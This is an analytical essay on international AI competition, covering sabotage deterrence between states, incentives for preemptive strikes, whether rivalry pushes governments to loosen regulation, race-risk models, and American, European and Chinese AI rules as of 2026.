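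Pimpale also thinks attacks on data centres or researchers would probably start wars. Hendrycks and colleagues agree that escalation is a danger, but they expect cyberattacks to make physical attacks unnecessary. They want governments to build data centres far from cities and to make clear in advance which actions would provoke which responses.

Secrecy makes this more difficult. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training runs are unpredictable even without sabotage, which would help saboteurs hide. But a leader who mistakes an attack for a software bug gets no warning to stop, and a leader who fears sabotage may blame a rival for an ordinary bug. They answer that each side's general readiness to sabotage the other must be common knowledge, even if individual attacks are secret.

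Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, points out that a state can't easily deter attacks it can't attribute. That makes rivals likely to try covert sabotage, but it doesn't make the result stable, because the victim might retaliate against the wrong country or respond in kind without proof.

Hendrycks and colleagues think the alternatives to MAIM are worse. They argue that a treaty to pause AI development would be "toothless" without a threat of force behind it, and that a crash programme to build superintelligence would invite attack. They may be right about both, but MAIM could still fail. Sabotage looks more likely to delay a bid for dominance than to prevent it, and each act of sabotage would carry some risk of war.

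### Why a declining power might strike early

A state that expects to be much weaker in a few years has a reason to fight while it still can. Suppose an attack on a rival's AI project would lower the chance of falling under that rival's control by d, but raise the chance of nuclear war by w. If V is how bad the state thinks foreign control would be and C is how bad it thinks nuclear war would be, it gains by attacking when

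dV > wC

If Beijing considered American domination half as bad as nuclear war, and believed an attack would cut the chance of domination from 30% to 10%, it would accept an increase of up to ten percentage points in the chance of nuclear war. Bombing data centres in Virginia could easily raise the chance by more than that, while covert sabotage probably would not. The result depends on what Beijing believes, and Mueller, like Pavel and colleagues, warns that such beliefs could lead to war even if they were wrong.

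In RAND's exercises, players who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage recommended more aggressive responses. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher writing in the same collection as Mueller, warns that a state might feel an "imperative to strike first" if it thought a rival was about to neutralise its nuclear deterrent.

Declining powers don't always act on this incentive. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, but it never attacked, and China tested a bomb in 1964. Winter-Levy gave a reason for similar restraint over AI, telling 80,000 Hours that leaders know what nuclear war would look like but have only a vague idea of what losing a race to AGI would mean.

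A leader can also reduce its rivals' incentive to attack. Horowitz (2026) finds that nuclear states will probably use AI less dangerously if they are confident in their second-strike capability. In the example above, suppose Beijing was so sure its weapons would survive that it put the chance of American domination at only 6%, and thought an attack would cut this to 2%. It would then accept at most a two-percentage-point increase in the chance of nuclear war.

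The United States and the Soviet Union followed similar reasoning in 1972, when they signed a treaty limiting their missile defences. The United States left that treaty in 2002 and is now working on Golden Dome, a missile defence system that Pimpale compares to the orbital interceptors he proposes. Chinese planners have to consider whether better AI could one day make Golden Dome work.

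## Whether states gain by loosening regulation

A state that fears a rival's future strength may respond by loosening its own rules. Permits, safety tests and liability create regulatory friction, the delay and cost they add to building or using a technology. Many people expect this friction to slow AI down, much as it slowed nuclear power. In 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI* (2024), Shulman, a researcher, argued that competition between states would make it much harder for friction to slow AI.

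### The argument from regulatory friction

Shulman's reasoning runs roughly like this:

1. Rules slow the construction of power stations, factories and data centres, and the use of AI inside them.
2. Delay costs little when growth is slow. If AI and robots could multiply a country's income many times over, delay would cost a fortune.
3. A rival that grew much faster could soon afford much stronger armed forces, so its growth would be a threat as well as a missed opportunity.
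4. Each state would therefore loosen its rules, or do so once it saw others pulling ahead.

Rich countries already tolerate costly regulation. Shulman points out that legal limits on building have raised house prices in New York and San Francisco to several times the cost of construction. But China and Dubai have built cities quickly, and he expects more places to allow rapid construction when the rewards are larger. He thinks that if the United States refused to allow an automated economy and the UAE could raise its income a hundredfold by allowing one, the UAE would go ahead, and stricter countries would then feel pressure to follow. AI could also make compliance cheaper by doing the work of lawyers and officials.

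A small country that wanted to become such a haven would still need chips. The UAE got American chips by accepting Washington's conditions, so if the United States restricted AI at home, it could probably restrict it in the haven too, at least until the haven could make its own chips or buy good ones from China.

### What two years of delay would cost

Suppose two economies start out the same size. One loosens its rules and grows 30% a year, while the other's rules hold it to 3%. After two years the first is 1.30² / 1.03², or about 1.6, times as large as the second. At today's growth rates, two years of looser rules would hardly change their relative size.

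| Growth with loose rules | Growth with strict rules | Ratio after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 2% | 1.02 |
| 30% | 25% | 1.08 |
| 30% | 3% | 1.6 |
| 100% | 3% | 3.8 |

If the stricter country then dropped its rules and also grew at 30%, the ratio would stay at 1.6, equivalent to about 21 months of growth at that rate.

The military threat would depend on the size of the gap in output. If the rival spent 3% of its output on its armed forces and had an economy 1.6 times as large, the stricter country could match that spending with 4.8% of its own output. The United States spent a larger share than that for most of the Cold War. If the rival's economy were 3.8 times as large, the stricter country would have to spend over 11%, which few countries have managed for long in peacetime. A country with nuclear weapons might not need to match its rival's spending.

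The 1.6 figure also depends on rules alone separating 3% growth from 30%. If a shortage of chips, or work that only people can do, held growth down anyway, a government could abolish every permit and gain little. The second row of the table may be closer to the effect of most rules, since a rule that cuts growth from 30% to 25% leaves a country only 8% behind after two years.

### Nuclear power, nuclear weapons and smuggled machines

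People who expect regulation to hold AI back often cite nuclear power, which could have been cheap and has killed far fewer people than coal. Shulman thinks the comparison fails because so little was at stake. France got plenty of cheap electricity from its reactors but could not sell it to the whole world, and no country lost the Cold War for lack of civilian nuclear power. By contrast, every great power built nuclear weapons or relied on an ally that had them.

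Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, also think AI regulation will be more like nuclear arms control than the regulation of nuclear energy. They list ways a government could slow AI's economic effects, such as restricting the largest training runs, banning unsupervised AI from courtrooms and hospitals, or using copyright law to withhold training data. Training takes so much computing power that inspectors could enforce limits on it for a while, but developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less. The human brain shows that human-level intelligence can run on very little energy, so enforcement might eventually require surveillance on a scale no government has attempted.

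Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that regulation could delay explosive growth but is "unlikely" to block it. Their main historical example is Britain, which banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers during the industrial revolution. Smugglers took both abroad from the 1780s until Britain gave up in the 1840s. This is good evidence that a state can't easily keep a valuable technology from foreigners, but weaker evidence about domestic regulation, because Britain was not trying to slow its own factories.

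Arms control is a less hopeful precedent for small countries than for large ones. It has not stopped nuclear proliferation, but only nine states have nuclear weapons when many more could have built them. If AI regulation worked equally well, a few powers would have the most capable systems and most other states would go without.

Shulman doesn't expect states to go as fast as they can. If the economy doubled every few months, voters and diplomats could not keep up. He compares it to electing a British prime minister in 1800 and leaving him in office for the whole industrial revolution. He thinks the great powers could slow growth significantly if they agreed on how to limit the military danger, and he is open to debate on whether the chance of that is 10% or 90%. But all the great powers would have to join in restricting AI, unlike nuclear power, which a country can restrict on its own. He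 wants governments to set up ways to track chips years before they are needed, because there might be no time later.

### When competition makes states take more risk

According to the friction argument, a state that loosens its rules grows faster. Loosening them may also make an accident more likely, and that accident could hurt rivals too. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), models when rivals accept that danger.

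In the GovAI model, two states compete to be the first to deploy a powerful technology. Each turn, a state may learn more about the technology, then decides whether to wait or deploy. Deploying the most powerful version it can build gives a state the best chance of winning, but also the highest risk of a disaster that harms both. A weaker version is safer because the state understands it better. A state that has fully mastered the technology can use it without risk.

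The winner gets a payoff of 0, the loser gets −e, and both get −1 if there is a disaster. Here e stands for enmity, or how much a state minds losing. It is always less than 1, so the model leaves out governments that would prefer a shared disaster to defeat.

Take two states that are level, and suppose each expects the other to wait until it has mastered the technology. A state that waits has an even chance of losing, which costs it e/2 on average. If it deploys a cautious version early, the race ends that turn with probability P, and there is a probability d that it ends in disaster. It follows from the payoffs that deploying early is worthwhile when

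eP/2 > d

With P at 12% and d at 1%, a state deploys early if e is above about 0.17. Both states therefore wait if losing is a tenth as bad as a disaster, and both deploy early if it is half as bad.

A state that is behind faces a harder choice, because it understands even its simple version poorly. Stafford and colleagues find that its behaviour depends on both enmity and how well that simple version works:

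| Enmity | How well the laggard's version works | What the laggard does | If it catches up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | Well or badly | Waits, and so does the leader | The race stays safe |
| Moderate | Well or badly | Waits | The shared risk rises |
| High | Badly | Waits | The shared risk rises |
| High | Fairly well | Deploys early and cuts corners | The shared risk falls |

The last row is surprising. A desperate laggard with a decent chance of winning takes big risks, and the leader may then take more risk too, to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster. Once the laggard catches up, it can get the same performance more safely.

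Chinese AI models are only months behind American ones, so China looks like a capable laggard. If Beijing thought American dominance would be nearly as bad as a catastrophe, a somewhat longer American lead could make it more reckless, while a much longer one might make it give up. Stafford and colleagues warn against using their model to decide whom to help or hold back. They would rather reduce enmity, a step that never increases the risk in their model.

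Making a technology slightly safer can also backfire. In one example with fairly low enmity, the laggard holds back if its most powerful version has more than about a 17% chance of causing a disaster, and above 20% the leader holds back too. Research that cut the danger from 21% to 16% would lead both to deploy those versions, and disaster could become more likely overall. A larger improvement would make everyone safer, and so would a small one if the states were already deploying their most dangerous versions.

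The model has a finish line and a fixed rate of progress, so it doesn't cover cases where rules slow research or where being second is only a little worse than being first. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, vary how decisive a small lead is, and find that races where it is more decisive are usually more dangerous. Explosive growth would probably make a small lead more decisive, so states would be most tempted to loosen safety rules when doing so was most dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that states compete less when they learn they are far apart, but cut safety drastically when they learn they are close.

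### Rules that slow construction and rules that make AI safer

Governments could loosen some rules without making a disaster more likely. For example, a planning rule that delays a power line for years to protect a village's view does nothing to keep AI under control. By contrast, testing whether a model can help build a biological weapon protects people in every country and may take only weeks.

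The losses are also very different. If a rule delayed the whole economy of a country growing at 30% a year, a two-week delay would leave output 1% lower than it would otherwise have been, and a two-year delay would leave it 41% lower. Both figures are too high for real tests and permits, which delay only part of the economy, but a government that wanted faster growth would still do better to start with the rules on the grid than with those on laboratories. Short delays would matter much more if growth became extremely fast. If the economy doubled every three months, even a two-week delay would leave output 10% lower.

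Some rules may speed up AI adoption by making people trust the technology. Navigating AI Risks' *Regulate or Compete*, a newsletter article from about 2023, gives the example of credit cards. In the early 1970s, American card companies often made customers pay for fraudulent purchases. Congress limited customers' liability in 1974, which made people more willing to use cards. The companies later developed some of the first commercial neural networks to detect fraud. If Ding is right that widespread use matters more than invention, rules like this could make a country stronger.

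The history of nuclear power supports both sides. Shulman blames excessive safety rules for making it too expensive, while Navigating AI Risks blames poor enforcement of safety rules for the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan, which turned the public against the industry. Both can be right, since lax enforcement can lead to an accident, which can lead to excessive rules. If a state skips safety tests to save a few weeks, an accident and the rules that follow might delay it by years.

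Rules that reserve work for people could reduce output more than any other kind of regulation. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate how much output would grow if AI became infinitely productive at every task except a fraction f, and the economy's other resources moved to the tasks that remain. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, output is multiplied by 1/f². If the law reserved 10% of tasks for people, output could rise up to 100-fold, and if it reserved 20%, up to 25-fold. A country that reserved 20% would be far richer than any today, but only a quarter as rich as one that reserved 10%. Requiring a doctor to approve every prescription could therefore reduce output more in the long run than requiring a test before a model's release, although patients might want to keep the rule anyway.

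### American law

The Trump administration and many Republicans in Congress have tried to override state AI laws, arguing in part that fifty sets of rules would hold back American companies. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reports that Republicans were trying again by November. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) describes a federal proposal that singled out a Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination" that the state had already repealed.

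In 2026 members of Congress began to offer federal rules in exchange for limits on state rules. In June Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft House bill. It would make large developers address and disclose "catastrophic" risks and would bar states for three years from regulating the development of AI models, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group complained the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

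A Senate draft in September went further. It would override state laws, but it would also give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Overriding state laws need not loosen regulation, because one national rule could be stricter than most state laws and still cheaper to follow.

Congress passed neither draft before the November elections. In late September, News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026) described a "relatively toothless" measure on AI's electricity costs as the only plausible action before the elections.

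The Democrats then won both houses of Congress, as *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026) reports. More than half of voters had called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their choice, according to *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026). Senate Democrats took this as a reason to act, though it doesn't show what those voters wanted. *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move* (Associated Press, 2026) describes them debating how to set up guardrails quickly. In a letter published by his office (2026), Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado asked his party's leaders to support outside evaluation of AI and consider banning "Recursive Self-Improvement", meaning AI that improves itself without human control.

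Banning recursive self-improvement would mean giving up the feedback loop that Aschenbrenner expects to decide the contest with China. The letter lists many dangers from AI, including war and blackouts, but does not mention China.

Any such law would probably need Trump's signature. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) expects the threat of a veto to push Congress towards lighter rules. According to Hickenlooper's letter, the Democrats could hold as many as 56 of the Senate's 100 seats, well short of the 67 votes needed to override a veto.

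The country with the most advanced AI may be about to tighten its rules, which seems to count against the prediction that competing states will loosen theirs. But AI has added little to American growth so far, so voters who want to slow it down would not yet give up much income. Erdil and Besiroglu also acknowledged that visible AI failures, of which there were several in 2026, might frighten people into regulating. A better test of Shulman's argument would be whether Congress still wanted to hold AI back if growth reached 10%.

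### Competition among American states

American states compete with each other for investment, and a company can move between them much more easily than between the United States and China. Texas and Virginia attracted many data centres partly by exempting their equipment from sales tax. California has regulated AI more than most states, yet OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia all have their headquarters there.

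California can do this partly because moving away would not free a company from its rules. One of its laws requires developers to disclose what data they used to train AI systems they offer to Californians, so a developer in Texas must comply if it wants Californian customers. Elon Musk's company xAI asked a court to suspend the law and lost, and California has defended that decision on appeal, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. A data centre, by contrast, can serve Californians from almost anywhere, so strict building rules are more likely to drive it away.

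A large market such as the EU can impose safety rules on foreign companies that want to sell there, but its planning rules affect only what they build in Europe. It also can't use access to its market to regulate foreign armies or laboratories that use their AI internally, and those uses matter most for military dominance.

### Europe's delay and China's rules

The EU has loosened, or at least postponed, some of its AI rules. Its AI Act sets special duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment in force since July postponed these duties from August 2026 to December 2027 for some systems, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for others. The amendment also banned AI "nudification" apps, which make fake nude pictures of people.

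The Digital Omnibus fits the friction argument only loosely. European officials wanted to help their companies compete, but they also postponed duties because the technical standards companies needed to comply were late. Those duties have little to do with why Europe is behind in frontier AI. Europe has too few chips, expensive electricity and much less money to spend, and delaying the rules for hiring software changes none of that. The delay may help smaller European companies use AI sooner, though some customers might have trusted them more with the rules in place.

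China shows that a country can regulate AI heavily and still compete. Navigating AI Risks notes that a broad crackdown on technology companies in 2021 cut their market value by about $1 trillion. In 2022 Beijing began requiring companies to submit security assessments of the algorithms that recommend content. It then proposed rules that strictly controlled what chatbots could say and made their developers liable for it. The final version, in force since August 2023, was milder and exempted systems that companies do not offer to the Chinese public.

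These rules have not stopped Chinese laboratories from staying within months of the American frontier. They mostly protect the Communist Party's control of information, for which it evidently accepts some lost growth. They slow the release of chatbots more than the construction of factories or power stations. China may therefore combine strict rules on AI output with looser rules on what its companies build, which suits a country that hopes to win through manufacturing.

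Chinese people also seem to trust AI more. In a survey cited by Navigating AI Risks, 78% of Chinese respondents thought products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 35% of Americans. China's rules may have little to do with this, since incomes there have also risen quickly alongside new technology. But distrust can itself slow the development and use of AI if it leads American towns to reject data centres or patients to refuse treatment by AI.

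### Permits for power plants and data centres

Regulatory friction may hold the United States back most in electricity, since China already generates more than twice as much. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Queued Up* (2024) found that a typical American power project completed in 2023 took nearly five years from requesting a grid connection to starting operation, up from less than two years in 2008. An AI company can train several generations of models in five years. Much of the delay comes from crowded transmission lines and a long queue of applicants, so faster permits alone would not remove it.

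People who live near a data centre often bear burdens that the rest of the country does not. Hickenlooper's letter mentions families worried about their energy bills and farmers worried about water. A national government that believes it is in a race may want to overrule them, but that could provoke a wider revolt against AI. It could instead make data-centre owners pay for new power lines and compensate their neighbours. That would add to the cost of each site but might get it built sooner, because fewer people would have a reason to block it.

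AI could also make approvals easier without a change in the law, by preparing applications and checking designs. But opponents of a power line, for example, could use the same AI to write better objections, and courts would then have more applications and objections to read.

### Whether companies use fear of China to avoid rules

Critics say that technology companies exaggerate the Chinese threat to avoid regulation. Responsible Statecraft's *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'* (about 2024) reports that Meta had spent more than $85 million on the American Edge Project, a campaign group that called AI regulation "pro-China legislation" in its advertisements. The investor Marc Andreessen has said that when he brings up China, policymakers who wanted to regulate AI start talking about beating the Chinese instead.

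Companies have also used the argument against rules that have little to do with frontier AI. Navigating AI Risks reports that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, told Congress at a privacy hearing that American companies needed room to innovate in areas like facial recognition or they would fall behind Chinese ones. A trade association representing Meta, Google and Amazon made a similar case against breaking up large companies. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, said that China was "not busy stopping things because of regulation", which is hard to reconcile with the crackdown of 2021.

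An argument can be convenient for AI companies and still be true. Shulman has no AI products to sell, and he reaches a similar conclusion about the pressure on states. China has also become a stronger competitor. Navigating AI Risks argued in about 2023 that the American lead was large enough to allow time for guardrails, partly because China's best alternative to ChatGPT was so poor. The lead is now a matter of months, so it is no longer safe to assume there is time. The industry isn't united against rules either, since Anthropic has asked for mandatory outside testing, and OpenAI for an international body that could slow development.

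But a short lead doesn't justify opposing every rule. Two weeks of testing would use up about a tenth of a five-month lead if the company had to stop all other work, and less if it could keep working on its next model. Companies could fairly object to a law that made them publish how they trained a model, because Chinese laboratories could read it too. If a law instead made them report accidents privately to a regulator, China would learn nothing unless somebody leaked the reports.
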